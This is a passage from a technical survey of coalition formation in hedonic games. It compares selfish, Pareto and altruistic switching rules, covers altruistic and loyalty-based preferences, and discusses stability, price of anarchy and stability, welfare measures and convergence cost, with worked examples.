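The devices in Chu and colleagues' system are a harder case. The system has an incentive scheme because training is costly and selfish devices may refuse to take part without a reward. Such a device has no reason to accept a switch that lowers its payoff, which the altruistic rule may require. Chu and colleagues say that members can divide a coalition's total in any way, so suitable payments could make the rule work. But their formula shares the training revenue in proportion to the data each device contributes, which doesn't compensate a device for moving.

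People and firms might agree to the rule in a contract. For example, an employer may assign staff to the teams where they are most useful and pay a salary that compensates them for less pleasant assignments. The contract has to cover staying as well as moving, because B gains 1 by leaving the grand coalition and would not stay under an agreement that only required it to join.

### Requiring the mover to gain as well

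A compromise is to allow a switch only if it raises both total welfare W and the mover's payoff. Zech and Bullinger mention this rule as an example of a requirement that goes beyond counting who gains and who loses. Under this rule, no player ever moves at its own expense, and the switching always ends because every switch raises W. In the four-player game where F keeps following L, the rule blocks F's first move, which would lower W from 8 to 6.

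The compromise rule allows every Pareto switch, since these are both selfish and altruistic. It also allows switches that harm a bystander, as long as the others gain more. In the game with A, B and C, it allows 9 of the 24 possible switches, compared with 6 under the Pareto rule, 10 under the altruistic rule and 12 under the selfish rule. The only altruistic switch it forbids is B joining A and C.

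This one difference is enough to make the result depend on who moves first. Suppose A and B start together and C is alone:

- If A moves first, it leaves B for C and W rises from 2 to 6. B would lose 1 by joining them, so the run ends there.
- If C moves first, it joins A and B and W rises from 2 to 8. B would now gain 1 by leaving, but this would lower W to 6, so the run ends in the grand coalition.

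The selfish rule can end only at 6 in this game, and the altruistic rule always ends at 8. The compromise rule can end at either, because a partition that is stable under the selfish rule or the altruistic rule is also stable under the compromise rule.

When C moves first, B ends up with −1 even though it never makes a move that harms itself. Its payoff falls when C arrives, and the rule then prevents it from leaving. The compromise rule therefore needs enforcement too, but only to stop players from leaving, not to make them move.

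Payments that split each pair's joint value equally remove the conflict between the two conditions. The mover's gain is then always half the rise in W, so any switch that meets one condition also meets the other, and the compromise rule becomes the altruistic rule. After A has joined C, B gains 1 by joining them, so the run continues until W reaches 8, whoever moves first.

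## When altruism means caring about friends

The altruistic rule leaves players' payoffs unchanged and restricts which switches they may make. Another line of research builds altruism into the preferences, so that players care how their friends fare and switch selfishly according to those preferences. Nguyen, Rey and colleagues (2016) introduced this model in *Altruistic Hedonic Games*, and Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) extended it in a journal article of the same title.

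### Base values

Each player divides the others into friends and enemies, where an enemy is simply anyone who isn't a friend. Friendship is mutual. With n players, player i's base value for coalition C is

vᵢ(C) = n × (number of i's friends in C) − (number of i's enemies in C).

Base values form a symmetric additively separable game in which friends value each other at n and enemies at −1. A player has fewer than n enemies, so one more friend outweighs any number of enemies. Players therefore prefer the coalition with more friends and, if the numbers of friends are equal, the one with fewer enemies. Below, W is the sum of base values.

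An altruist also takes its friends' base values into account. Nguyen and colleagues show that the obvious way to do this, letting friends vote whenever a player is indifferent between two coalitions, can produce intransitive preferences. In their seven-player example, player 1 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In each comparison, only one of player 1's friends belongs to both coalitions, and it is a different friend each time.

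### The three degrees

Nguyen and colleagues average the friends' values instead, counting only friends in the same coalition. If there are none, the average is 0. M is a number large enough that the term it multiplies always decides first (n⁴ is enough). A player's payoff from coalition C is then:

- **Selfish-first:** M × vᵢ(C) + the average of its friends' values
- **Equal treatment:** the average of its own value and its friends' values
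- **Altruistic treatment:** vᵢ(C) + M × the average of its friends' values

A selfish-first player considers its friends' values only when its own values are tied. Under altruistic treatment, a player considers its friends' values first and uses its own only to break ties.

In one of their examples, five players form a chain, 1–2–3–4–5, and each is friends only with its neighbours. For player 3, in the middle, some of the values are:

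| Coalition | Player 3's value | Average of its friends' values | Average including player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2,3} | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {2,3,4} | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| {2,3,4,5} | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In {2,3,4,5}, players 3 and 4 each have two friends and one enemy, so each has a value of 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. Player 2 has one friend and two enemies, so its value is 3. In {1,2,3}, player 3's value is only 4, but its friend player 2 is with both of its own friends and has a value of 10.

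The three degrees of altruism rank these two coalitions differently. A selfish-first player 3 prefers {2,3,4,5}, because 9 is more than 4. Under altruistic treatment it prefers {1,2,3}, because 10 is more than 6. Under equal treatment it is indifferent, because both coalitions have a value of 7. Its favourite coalition is {2,3,4} if it is selfish-first, the grand coalition under equal treatment, and {1,2,3} or its mirror image {3,4,5} under altruistic treatment.

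Averaging keeps players from preferring large coalitions just because they contain more friends, but it can also lead a player to prefer a coalition that leaves out a friend. Under altruistic treatment, player 3 would rather be with player 2 alone than with both of its friends, players 2 and 4. Those two are enemies, so adding player 4 lowers the average value player 3's friends assign to the coalition from 5 to 4.

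A variant uses the minimum instead of the average, for groups that suffer when one member is unhappy. Kerkmann and colleagues give an example in which a player's own value is 22 in two coalitions. Its three friends have values of 13, 13 and 22 in the first, and 22, 31 and 4 in the second. The player prefers the second coalition under the average (19 versus 16), but the first under the minimum (13 versus 4). This holds for all three degrees of altruism.

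### Which partitions are stable

A Nash-stable partition always exists, even if players differ in their degree of altruism. Kerkmann and colleagues construct one by putting each player who has no friends in a separate coalition and everyone else in one large coalition. Everyone in the large coalition has a friend there, so they prefer staying to being alone or joining a friendless player.

Such a partition can be far from the best one. If two pairs of friends have no friendships between them, the grand coalition is Nash-stable and has a W of 8, but keeping the pairs separate gives 16.

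Under selfish-first preferences, a better choice is to put players together exactly when a chain of friendships connects them. This partition is always strictly core-stable, meaning no group can form its own coalition so that at least one member gains and none loses. Every player already has all its friends in its coalition, so a member of a breakaway group would lose out unless all its friends joined too, then all their friends, and so on. The group would therefore contain at least one entire original coalition, and any further players would only add enemies.

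This partition can fail under equal treatment and altruistic treatment. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are all friends, and a chain of friendships runs from player 3 to player 8. In the grand coalition, the average of the friends' values is 15.5 for players 1 and 2, and 11 for player 3. If these three leave together, the average rises to 16 for each of them. Under altruistic treatment all three want to leave, although player 3 loses a friend and its own value falls from 20 to 16. The same group would leave under equal treatment.

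With the minimum, some games have no strictly core-stable partition. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are all friends, and so are players 3, 4 and 5. Players 1 and 2 like {1,2,3} best, players 4 and 5 like {3,4,5} best, and player 3 likes both equally. No partition can contain both coalitions, because player 3 is in each. The members of a missing coalition could form it, which would make two of them better off and player 3 no worse off.

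It is not known whether a partition with ordinary core stability, which rules out only moves that benefit every member of the group that moves, always exists under equal or altruistic treatment. *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* (2017) contains the conjecture that one does. In *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, Rothe and Schlotter (2025) list the difficulty of deciding existence as an open question.

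Kerkmann and colleagues had proved that checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete under selfish-first preferences. Rothe and Schlotter solve four related problems by proving the same for equal and altruistic treatment, each with either the average or the minimum.

Their proofs start from the problem of deciding whether a network contains a clique of size k, a set of k points that are all linked to one another. Each point, each link and each end of a link becomes a group of players, which forms a coalition in the partition to be checked. One player in each group represents it and has friends outside. These representatives will break away only if they have enough friends in the new coalition, which requires many links among the chosen points. Some of them also need fewer enemies than they have now, which limits the size of the coalition. Both conditions can hold only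 if the chosen points form a clique, so a fast test for core stability would also detect such cliques quickly.

| Question | Selfish-first | Equal treatment | Altruistic treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a Nash-stable partition always exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a core-stable partition always exist? | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does a strictly core-stable partition always exist? | Yes | No, with the minimum | No, with the minimum |
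| How hard is it to check Nash stability? | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| How hard is it to check core stability? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

### Caring about friends can lower total welfare

Because the game is symmetric, each switch changes W by twice the change in the mover's base value. If players cared only about their own base values, every switch would raise W, so switching would always end. But W falls whenever a player accepts a lower base value for the sake of its friends.

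In the five-player chain with partition {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}, player 3 gains under equal or altruistic treatment by leaving player 4 to join players 1 and 2. Its own value falls from 5 to 4, but the average of its friends' values rises from 5 to 10, and the average including itself rises from 5 to 7. But W falls from 20 to 18, so the altruistic rule would forbid the switch.

Player 3 counts only the friends in its own coalition. Once it leaves player 4, it ignores the drop in player 4's value from 5 to 0. It also ignores player 1, who is not its friend and loses 1.

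Switching can even go on forever. For example, suppose four players, F, L, X and Y, use altruistic treatment and start in the coalitions {F,L,X} and {Y}. L is friends with everyone, and there are no other friendships.

1. L leaves for Y. The average of its friends' values rises from 3 to 4, while its own value falls from 8 to 4. W falls from 14 to 6.
2. F, now with only an enemy, follows L. W rises to 14 again.
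3. L leaves F and Y for X, for the same reason as in step 1.
4. F follows L, which restores the first partition.

L leaves because F's low value lowers the average, and F follows because L is its only friend. The cycle depends on who moves. If Y joined the others at the start, the result would be the grand coalition, which is Nash-stable. From every partition, some sequence of switches leads to the grand coalition, so a run in which the moving player is chosen at random ends with probability 1.

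The same four switches also form a cycle under equal treatment with the minimum. With the average, L would stay with F and X because its own high value also counts, but a cycle appears if X and Y each have two more friends, making eight players in total. L's average is then 14 with F and X's group and 15 with Y's group, so L again moves back and forth and F follows.

Selfish-first switching with averages always ends, because no partition can recur. A switch that raises the mover's own value also raises W. In every other switch, the mover's own value stays the same and only its friends' average rises, which leaves W unchanged. The mover then has as many friends and as many enemies in the new coalition as in the old one. Such a switch raises the sum of the squares of all players' friend counts, where a player's friend count is the number of friends in its own coalition. The mover's count doesn't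 change, and the sum rises by twice the difference between the combined counts of its friends in the new coalition after the switch and those of its friends in the old coalition before it.

The Pareto rule also still ends under every degree, since its guarantee covers all hedonic games.

### Minimums and loyalty

A player who cares about its least happy friend can raise the minimum by leaving that friend out of the coalition. In a five-player example from Rothe and Schlotter, a, b and c are all friends with one another, as are b, c and d, and e's only friend is d. The base values of a, b, c, d and e in the grand coalition are 8, 14, 14, 14 and 2. If the other four leave e behind, their values become 9, 15, 15 and 9, and e's becomes 0. When players consider the minimum of their friends' values, all four prefer to leave e behind under equal or altruistic treatment, even d, whose own value falls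 by 5. If they considered the average instead, b and c would object.

*Loyalty in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kober, 2021) extends the minimum to any hedonic game with numerical payoffs. A player is loyal to everyone with whom it would rather form a pair than be alone. Its new payoff is the minimum of its original payoff and the original payoffs of the coalition members to whom it is loyal. For base values, this is the same as equal treatment with the minimum.

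The new payoffs define another hedonic game, so the step can be repeated. In the grand coalition of the five-player chain, the base values are 2, 8, 8, 8 and 2. After one step, player 3 still has 8, because its two friends have 8. After two steps it has 2, because the first step lowered its friends' values to 2, the value of the players at the ends.

If loyalty is mutual, the payoffs stop changing after at most n steps. Each player's payoff is then the lowest original payoff among the coalition members connected to it by a chain of loyalty. The lowest payoff in a partition stays the same at every step.

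Under a mild condition that additively separable games meet, the final game always has a core-stable partition. Players connected by loyalty share the same payoff. The connected coalition with the highest payoff can therefore form first, then the best one among the remaining players, and so on. No player in an earlier coalition could do better in a later one. Bullinger and Kober prove that some core-stable partition is also Pareto-optimal in the final game.

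Loyalty makes it harder for a player to find its best coalition. With base values alone, that coalition consists of all its friends and no enemies. After one or more loyalty steps, finding it is NP-complete. A player may have to invite enemies to please its friends, and finding the smallest number of enemies needed is as hard as covering a set of items with as few subsets as possible. Bullinger (2023), in the thesis *Computing Desirable Outcomes in Coalition Formation*, also notes that loyalty leads to hard problems about stability.

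### Friends in other coalitions

Counting only friends in the same coalition can lead to strange preferences. In a ten-player example from *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games*, player 1 has three friends, players 2, 5 and 6, and compares two partitions:

| Partition | Value of player 1 | Value of player 2 | Values of players 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, everyone else alone | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
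| {1,5,6,7,8,9,10}, {2,3,4} | 16 | 20 | 5 and 5 |

Player 1 and all its friends have higher values in the second partition, but under equal or altruistic treatment, player 1 prefers the first. This is because it considers only player 2, who has 10, in the first partition, and only players 5 and 6, who have 5 each, in the second.

Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe therefore let players count all their friends, whichever coalition those friends are in. They add up the friends' values, since the number of friends counted is the same in every partition. Player 1 then prefers the second partition under all three degrees of altruism.

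Caring about friends in other coalitions takes the model outside hedonic games, because a player's welfare no longer depends only on its own coalition. Requiring consent only from the two coalitions involved in a switch no longer protects everyone the switch could harm. The paper therefore introduces total individual stability, under which any player can veto a switch that harms them.

The change also restores the link with total welfare. Suppose a switch gives player i k more friends and e more enemies in its coalition, where either number can be negative. The player's own value changes by nk − e. The sum of its friends' values changes by nk, because each friend it joins gains n and each friend it leaves loses n. Under equal treatment, the total change is 2nk − e. Since e is between −n and n, the sign of k determines whether the total rises or falls, and e matters only if k is 0.

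All three degrees therefore allow exactly the switches that raise the mover's own base value. Each such switch also raises W, so switching always ends. In the five-player chain, player 3 would no longer leave player 4, because player 2's gain of 5 would only cancel player 4's loss of 5, and player 3's own value would fall.

The degrees of altruism still differ when several players move together. In another ten-player example by Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe, players 8, 9 and 10 are all friends, and player 8 has one more friend, player 7. Players 8, 9 and 10 would leave the grand coalition together under equal or altruistic treatment, but not under selfish-first preferences. Leaving would lower player 8's own value from 24 to 20 but raise the sum of its own and its friends' values from 74 to 76. According to Rothe and Schlotter, checking core stability is coNP-complete in this wider model too.

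## Comparing total welfare: what can be proved about each rule

Two ratios measure how far a rule's stable partitions fall short of the best total welfare. The price of anarchy is the highest W of any partition divided by the W of the worst stable partition. The price of stability divides by the W of the best stable partition instead. Both depend on the rule, because the rule determines which partitions are stable. In the game with A, B and C, for example, the price of anarchy is 8/6 under the selfish rule, 8/2 under the Pareto rule and 8/8 under the altruistic rule.

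Both ratios count every stable partition, including those that a run would rarely or never reach from the usual starting points.

### When the ratios are meaningless

When P, Q and R are all alone, the Pareto rule allows no switch and W is 0, so the price of anarchy would be 6/0. When W is negative, the ratio can move closer to 1 as the outcome gets worse. In the game with the undesired guest, the highest W is 2 and the Pareto rule can stop at −1, which gives a ratio of −2. If it stopped at −100 instead, the ratio would be −0.02. In *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini (2016) set their version of the ratio to infinity whenever W is zero or less in any partition the ratio covers.

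Under the selfish rule, there may be no stable partition whose welfare can serve as the ratio's denominator. Elkind and colleagues add that a good bound on the ratio is then little reassurance, because players may cycle among partitions with arbitrarily low welfare.

The ratios also depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 1 to every payoff in the game with A, B and C leaves the switches and stable partitions unchanged, but it lowers the price of anarchy under the Pareto rule from 8/2 = 4 to 11/5 = 2.2. The difference between the best and worst totals stays at 6. A ratio is therefore informative only if a payoff of zero has a meaning, such as what a player gets when alone.

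The same problem arises with costs, where the ratio is the highest stable cost over the lowest possible cost. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) studies players on a line who want companions close to them, and finds an unbounded price of anarchy in almost every variant. If there are only two positions and two coalitions, separating the players by position has zero cost, so any stable partition that mixes them makes the ratio infinite, however small its cost.

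### Bounds for particular games

In modified fractional games, a player's payoff is the average value it puts on its companions. In *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2018) show that when values are symmetric and non-negative, the price of anarchy for Nash-stable partitions with n players is at most n − 1. This is because a player who values its favourite companion at δ can always get at least δ/(n − 1) by joining that companion, and its payoff can never exceed δ.

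The price can come close to this limit. Suppose 100 players stand in a line and value only their neighbours, at 1 each. In the grand coalition W is 2, while dividing the line into 50 pairs of neighbours gives 100. Nobody wants to leave the grand coalition, because a player alone gets 0. Nobody leaves under the altruistic rule either, because W stays at 2 if a player at the end leaves and falls if anyone else does. The grand coalition is therefore stable under all three rules, with a fiftieth of the best total.

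If two neighbours could leave together, each would get 1. Monaco and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of players when values are 0 or 1 and any two players can move jointly.

With unequal values, even the best Nash-stable partition can have low total welfare. Suppose that in a group of 11, one popular player is the only player the others value. The popular player and a favoured partner value each other at 1, while the popular player and each of the other nine value each other at 0.01. Those nine all gain by joining the popular player, whatever coalition that player is in, so only the grand coalition is Nash-stable. Its W is about 0.22, compared with 2 if the favoured pair formed a coalition of their own.

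Core stability gives better guarantees in these games because players can't join a coalition uninvited. Repeatedly pairing the two remaining players with the highest mutual value, until no positive value is left, produces a core-stable partition with at least half the maximum W. The partition's W can be as low as half the maximum. For example, with four players in a line and values of 1, 1.01 and 1 between neighbours, the procedure pairs the middle two for a W of 2.02 and leaves the others alone, although two pairs would give 4.

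Games in which all members of a coalition receive the same payoff have no such constant bound. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that, with non-negative payoffs, both prices equal n for core-stable partitions. If the highest W were more than n times that of a core-stable partition, some player in the best partition would receive more than the stable partition's total. Everyone in that player's coalition would receive the same amount, so they would all leave the stable partition to form that coalition, contradicting core stability.

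In their matching example, one player gets slightly more than 1 alone, the grand coalition gives every player 1, and every other coalition gives its members 0. The player who does better alone stays out, so W is slightly more than 1 instead of n. With three or more players, the altruistic rule also stops there if everyone starts alone, because the first step towards the grand coalition never raises W.

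| Type of game | Kind of partition | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified fractional, symmetric, values 0 or 1 | Nash-stable | Up to order n | 1 |
| Modified fractional, symmetric, no negative values | Nash-stable | At most n − 1 | Up to order n |
| Modified fractional, symmetric, values 0 or 1 | Core-stable | 2 | 1 |
| Modified fractional, symmetric, any values | Core-stable | At most 4 | 2 |
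| Equal payoffs within each coalition | Core-stable | n | n |

### Pareto-optimal partitions can have negative welfare

Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini define the price of Pareto optimality as the highest W of any partition divided by the lowest W of any Pareto-optimal partition. They interpret it as the most a society can lose by refusing every change that harms any of its members. Every game has a Pareto-optimal partition, so there is always one to compare, unlike with the selfish price of anarchy.

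In additively separable games without negative values, the price of Pareto optimality is 1. Any two players with a positive joint value must already be together in a Pareto-optimal partition, since merging their coalitions would help at least one of them and harm nobody. With negative values, a Pareto-optimal partition may not maximize total welfare, even in symmetric games. Suppose player 1 and each of players 2 and 3 value each other at 1, while 2 and 3 value each other at −3. The grand coalition gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 2, −2 and −2, so W is −2. It is still Pareto-optimal, because no other partition gives player 1 a payoff of 2.

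In fractional games, where the divisor also counts the player itself, the price of Pareto optimality can grow without limit even if no value is negative. Suppose four players stand in a line, with values of 1, 200 and 1 between neighbours. Pairing each end player with its neighbour gives a W of 2, while pairing the two middle players gives 200. The outer pairs are still Pareto-optimal, because each end player gets its payoff of ½ only when it is alone with its neighbour.

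When values are 0 or 1, Elkind and colleagues prove that the price of Pareto optimality in symmetric fractional games is at most 2Δ(Δ + 1), where Δ is the largest number of friends any player has, and at most Δ + 2 if the network of friendships is a tree. One of their examples shows how one player's small loss can block a large gain in W. A central player has ten friends, each of whom has nine other friends, making 101 players. The grand coalition has a W of just under 2. Splitting it into ten groups, each containing one of the central player's friends and that friend's nine other friends, raises W to about 18. The central player stays with one of these groups and is the only one to lose, with utility falling from 0.099 to 0.091. This loss is enough to make the grand coalition Pareto-optimal.

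For modified fractional games with symmetric values of 0 or 1, they bound the price of Pareto optimality by 2. Bullinger (2020) lowers this bound to 1 in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, so every Pareto-optimal partition in these games maximizes W.

These upper bounds don't apply to the Pareto rule, which can stop at partitions that aren't Pareto-optimal. In the game with 100 players in a line, for example, the price of Pareto optimality is 1, but the Pareto rule can stop at the grand coalition, where total welfare is a fiftieth of the maximum.

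### What holds in every game

A partition with the highest W is stable under the altruistic rule and therefore also under the Pareto rule. If the highest W is positive, both rules have a price of stability of 1.

The selfish rule has no such guarantee. In the game with A, B and C, the grand coalition has the highest W, but B leaves it. Symmetric additively separable games are an exception, because selfish and altruistic switches are the same there.

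In general, the selfish price of stability has no upper limit. Suppose two partners get 1 each when they work together and 10 each when a specialist joins them. The specialist gets −1 with anyone else, a partner paired with only the specialist also gets −1, and anyone alone gets 0. In the only Nash-stable partition, the partners work together without the specialist, and W is 2. The grand coalition has a W of 19, and replacing 10 with larger numbers widens the gap without limit.

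Hasan measures welfare as what a coalition produces, which need not match what its members are paid. Under this measure, two participants are enough to produce an unlimited gap. Each participant produces ½ alone, and together they produce ρ, but the payment scheme gives each of them −1 for cooperating. They therefore stay apart and produce a total of 1, however large ρ is.

| | Selfish rule | Pareto rule | Altruistic rule |
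|---|---|---|---|
| Is a partition with the highest W always stable? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a switch lower W? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a switch lower the lowest payoff? | Yes | No | Yes |

Altruistic switching can therefore be applied after any other method without lowering total welfare. But this doesn't prove that using the altruistic rule from the start gives higher total welfare than using the selfish rule.

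### A trap for the Pareto and altruistic rules

Four players have these values:

- Player 1 values player 2 at −1, and player 2 values player 1 at 3.
- Players 3 and 4 value each other at 1.
- Players 1 and 3 value each other at 5, and so do players 2 and 4.
- Players 1 and 4 value each other at −10, and so do players 2 and 3.

The players start in {1,2}, {3,4}, where their payoffs are −1, 3, 1 and 1, so W is 4. Player 1 would gain by going alone, but the Pareto rule forbids this because player 2 would lose 3, and the altruistic rule forbids it because W would fall to 2. No player would gain by joining the other pair, since everyone has a −10 enemy there, and W would also fall. W therefore stays at 4 under both rules.

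The selfish rule lets player 1 leave. Three switches are then possible:

| Switch from {1}, {2}, {3,4} | Mover's payoff | W afterwards | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 joins 1 | 0 to 3 | 4 | The players are back at the start |
| 3 leaves 4 for 1 | 1 to 5 | 10 | 2 and 4 pair up |
| 4 leaves 3 for 2 | 1 to 5 | 10 | 1 and 3 pair up |

The second and third switches both lead to {1,3}, {2,4}, where everyone gets 5 and nobody wants to leave. W is then 20, the highest total in the game. If the program picks players with equal probability, the chance of returning to the start is one in three each time player 1 leaves. The chance of ten returns in a row is 1 in 59,049, and W reaches 20 with probability 1.

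The selfish rule succeeds because it accepts a temporary fall in W from 4 to 2. The other two rules can't cross that dip.

If we replace 5 with M and −10 with −2M, for any M above 3, the start and its W of 4 stay the same, but the best total becomes 4M. The selfish rule still reaches the best total with probability 1, so it can beat the other two rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

The outcome, however, depends on the order of play and the starting partition. If the players take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, player 1 leaves, player 2 follows, and players 3 and 4 have no reason to move. This repeats forever, with W alternating between 2 and 4. If all four start alone and each takes its best available option, all three rules reach the best total.

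### No rule always gives the highest total

Other games reverse the ranking. In the game with the specialist, everyone starts alone, and the selfish and Pareto rules stop once the partners have paired up. Under the altruistic rule, the specialist then joins them, which raises W from 2 to 19.

The Pareto rule can also reach a higher total than the altruistic rule, although it permits fewer switches. Let a and b value each other at 5, and let c and d value each other at 5. Player b values c at 14, c values b at −2, and all other values are −10. If everyone starts alone, only {a,b} and {c,d} can form under the Pareto rule, and they give the highest possible total, 20. Under the altruistic rule, if b moves first and chooses the largest rise in W, it joins c, which raises W to 12. The run then stops, because W would fall if b or c left or if a or d joined them.

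| Game and starting partition | Selfish rule | Pareto rule | Altruistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-player trap, from {1,2}, {3,4}, players picked at random | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Two partners and a specialist, from everyone alone | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| A, B and C, from the grand coalition | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| a, b, c and d, from everyone alone, b moving first | 20 | 20 | 12 |

For any two of the rules, the table contains a game where the first ends with higher total welfare and a game where the second does. One rule can therefore give higher welfare than another only within a particular class of games, or on average over some set of games and starting points.

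### What a total hides

Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player. In the game with A, B and C, the selfish rule does better by this measure, although the altruistic rule does better by W. The lowest payoff is 0 in the selfish rule's partition {A,C}, {B} and −1 in the altruistic rule's grand coalition.

*Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2025) studies this measure when each player divides the others into friends and enemies. If a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n, one enemy outweighs all possible friends. The lowest payoff is then positive only if every coalition has at least two members, all friends with each other. The best partition makes the smallest such coalition as large as possible.

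Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a partition whose lowest payoff is within a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ of the best possible, for any fixed ε above 0. A factor of n − 1 is achievable, because any partition into groups of at least two mutual friends gives everyone at least 1, and nobody can get more than n − 1. If each enemy lowers a player's payoff by only 1/n, so that friends matter most, a fast algorithm comes within a factor of 2 when everyone has at least two friends or when all friendships are mutual.

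If one player has no friends, the highest possible minimum is 0, and leaving everyone alone achieves it. The measure then ranks no outcome above leaving everyone alone, even if other players would benefit from forming coalitions.

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the payoffs, takes everyone's payoff into account but penalises very low ones. Pagano and Schlenga define it only for individually rational partitions, because multiplying two negative payoffs would give a positive number. Multiplying one player's values by 10 can change how partitions rank by total or lowest payoff, but not how they rank by Nash welfare, because every partition's Nash welfare is multiplied by the same factor.

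A version of one of their examples has four players. Players a, b and c are all friends with one another, and d's only friend is b. Friends value each other at 1, and enemies value each other at −4.

| Partition | Payoffs of a, b, c, d | W | Lowest payoff | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,c}, {b,d} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| {a,b,c}, {d} | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the first partition, the selfish and altruistic rules both let b leave d, which raises W, but the Pareto rule forbids this move. No player's payoff ever falls under the Pareto rule, so the lowest payoff cannot fall, and neither can the Nash welfare of an individually rational partition.

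The example also shows that a partition with the highest Nash welfare need not be Nash-stable, even in a symmetric game. It does satisfy a weaker condition, that no player can gain by switching coalitions with the consent of everyone left behind. Every partition of a symmetric game satisfies this condition if all payoffs are positive. Those left behind would consent only if none of them valued the mover above 0, and by symmetry the mover's payoff would then be 0 or less. Pagano and Schlenga point out that this covers even rough approximations of the highest Nash welfare, whereas no stability guarantee is known for partitions with nearly the highest W.

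Nash welfare and the lowest payoff can also move in opposite directions. When enemies are worth −n, Pagano and Schlenga prove that Nash welfare never falls if players start in an individually rational partition, move only with the consent of the coalition they join, and never leave exactly one player behind. Suppose six players form two groups of three mutual friends, and one player moves to the other group, where everyone is also its friend. The payoffs change from six 2s to four 3s and two 1s. Nash welfare rises from 2 to 2.08 and W rises from 12 to 14, but the lowest payoff falls from 2 to 1.

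### How hard the best total is to approximate

Comparing a rule's result with the best total is often impractical because the best total is hard to compute. Aziz and colleagues prove that finding a partition with the highest W is NP-hard even in symmetric additively separable games. Maximising the payoff of the best-off player is easy by comparison, because it only requires finding the player whose positive values have the largest sum and grouping it with everyone it likes.

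Getting close to the highest W is also hard. Bullinger and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ, even if the only values are −1, 0 and 1. In their proof, one player, the hub, and every other player value each other at 1. The others value each other at 0 if a given network links them and at −1 if it doesn't. The best partition puts the hub with the largest clique of linked players, and W is twice the size of that clique. A good approximation of the highest W would give a good approximation of the largest clique's size, which is known to be hard to approximate.

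In the same construction, all three rules can stop far below the best total. Suppose there are 101 players: the hub, 99 players who are all linked to one another, and a loner with no links. Everyone starts alone, and the loner joins the hub first. Anyone else who joined them would get 1 from the hub and −1 from the loner, and W wouldn't change. The hub would gain nothing by leaving the loner for one other player. All three rules therefore stop with a W of 2, while the best total is 198.

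Some classes of games allow better guarantees:

- If all the values in an additively separable game add up to zero or more, a randomised algorithm by Bullinger and colleagues comes within a factor proportional to log n.
- In modified fractional games, Bullinger gives a fast algorithm that always reaches at least half the highest W. The best partition never needs coalitions of more than three players.
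- In games with equal payoffs within each coalition, forming the highest-paying available coalition again and again comes within a factor of n. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that no fast algorithm can do much better, but if coalitions have at most two members, a standard matching algorithm finds the best total.

Matching also provides a useful starting partition in any additively separable game. The highest W can't exceed the sum of all the positive joint values of pairs. A round-robin tournament lets n players meet in every possible pair within n rounds, so in at least one round the pairs with positive joint values contribute at least 1/n of that sum. The best pairing therefore reaches at least 1/n of the highest W, and a fast algorithm can find such a pairing. Pareto or altruistic switching from that partition preserves the guarantee, but selfish switching may lose it unless the game is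 symmetric.

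## How many switches each rule needs

Papers that compare switching rules often report how fast each rule converges and how much total welfare it reaches. "Convergence speed" can mean the number of switches players make, the number of proposals they test (including those the rule rejects), the number of payoffs they calculate for these tests, or the number of messages they send and the time this takes.

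The number of switches and the number of proposals tested can differ widely for the same run. With 20 devices and 5 servers, there are 80 possible proposals. If only one offers a gain, a program that picks proposals at random will test 80 on average before finding it. If the new partition is stable, confirming this takes another 80. The run then has one switch but about 160 tested proposals.

### The cost of testing one proposal

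Suppose a player wants to move from one coalition of s members to another of the same size. The table shows what each rule requires, with the number for s = 5 in brackets.

| | Selfish rule | Pareto rule | Altruistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other players to consult | 0 | Up to 2s − 1 (9) | 2s − 1 (9) |
| What each of them reports | Nothing | Whether it would lose | How much it would gain or lose |
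| Payoffs to calculate | 2 | Up to 4s (20) | 4s (20) |
| Values to read in an additively separable game | 2s − 1 (9) | Up to 4s − 2 (18) | 4s − 2 (18) |

The last row leaves out values that don't involve the mover, because they cancel. A program that instead calculates the altruistic rule's four coalition totals from scratch reads 4s² − 4s + 2 values, or 82 when s is 5.

The Pareto rule often requires fewer checks than its maximum. The mover can drop a proposal without asking anyone if it wouldn't gain, and otherwise can stop asking at the first objection. The altruistic rule allows neither shortcut, because a switch may go ahead even if the mover and several others lose.

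For a single program that holds all the values, the Pareto and altruistic rules therefore take at most about twice as much work per proposal as the selfish rule. The gap is much larger when the players are separate devices. A selfish device may only need the member list of the other coalition, while an altruistic one needs nine replies. The delay is that of the slowest reply if all nine devices answer at once, or the sum of the delays if they answer in turn.

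### Why the Pareto rule tends to stop first

From any partition, the Pareto rule allows only switches that the selfish and altruistic rules also allow. Its longest sequence of switches from a given starting partition therefore can't be longer than the longest sequence under either of the other rules.

A particular run can still be longer, because the rules may lead to different partitions. In the earlier game with a, b, c and d, where b moves first and everyone starts alone, the run under the altruistic rule stops after one switch with a W of 12. The runs under the Pareto and selfish rules both reach 20, after two and three switches respectively. The selfish rule takes three because b first joins c, who then leaves for d.

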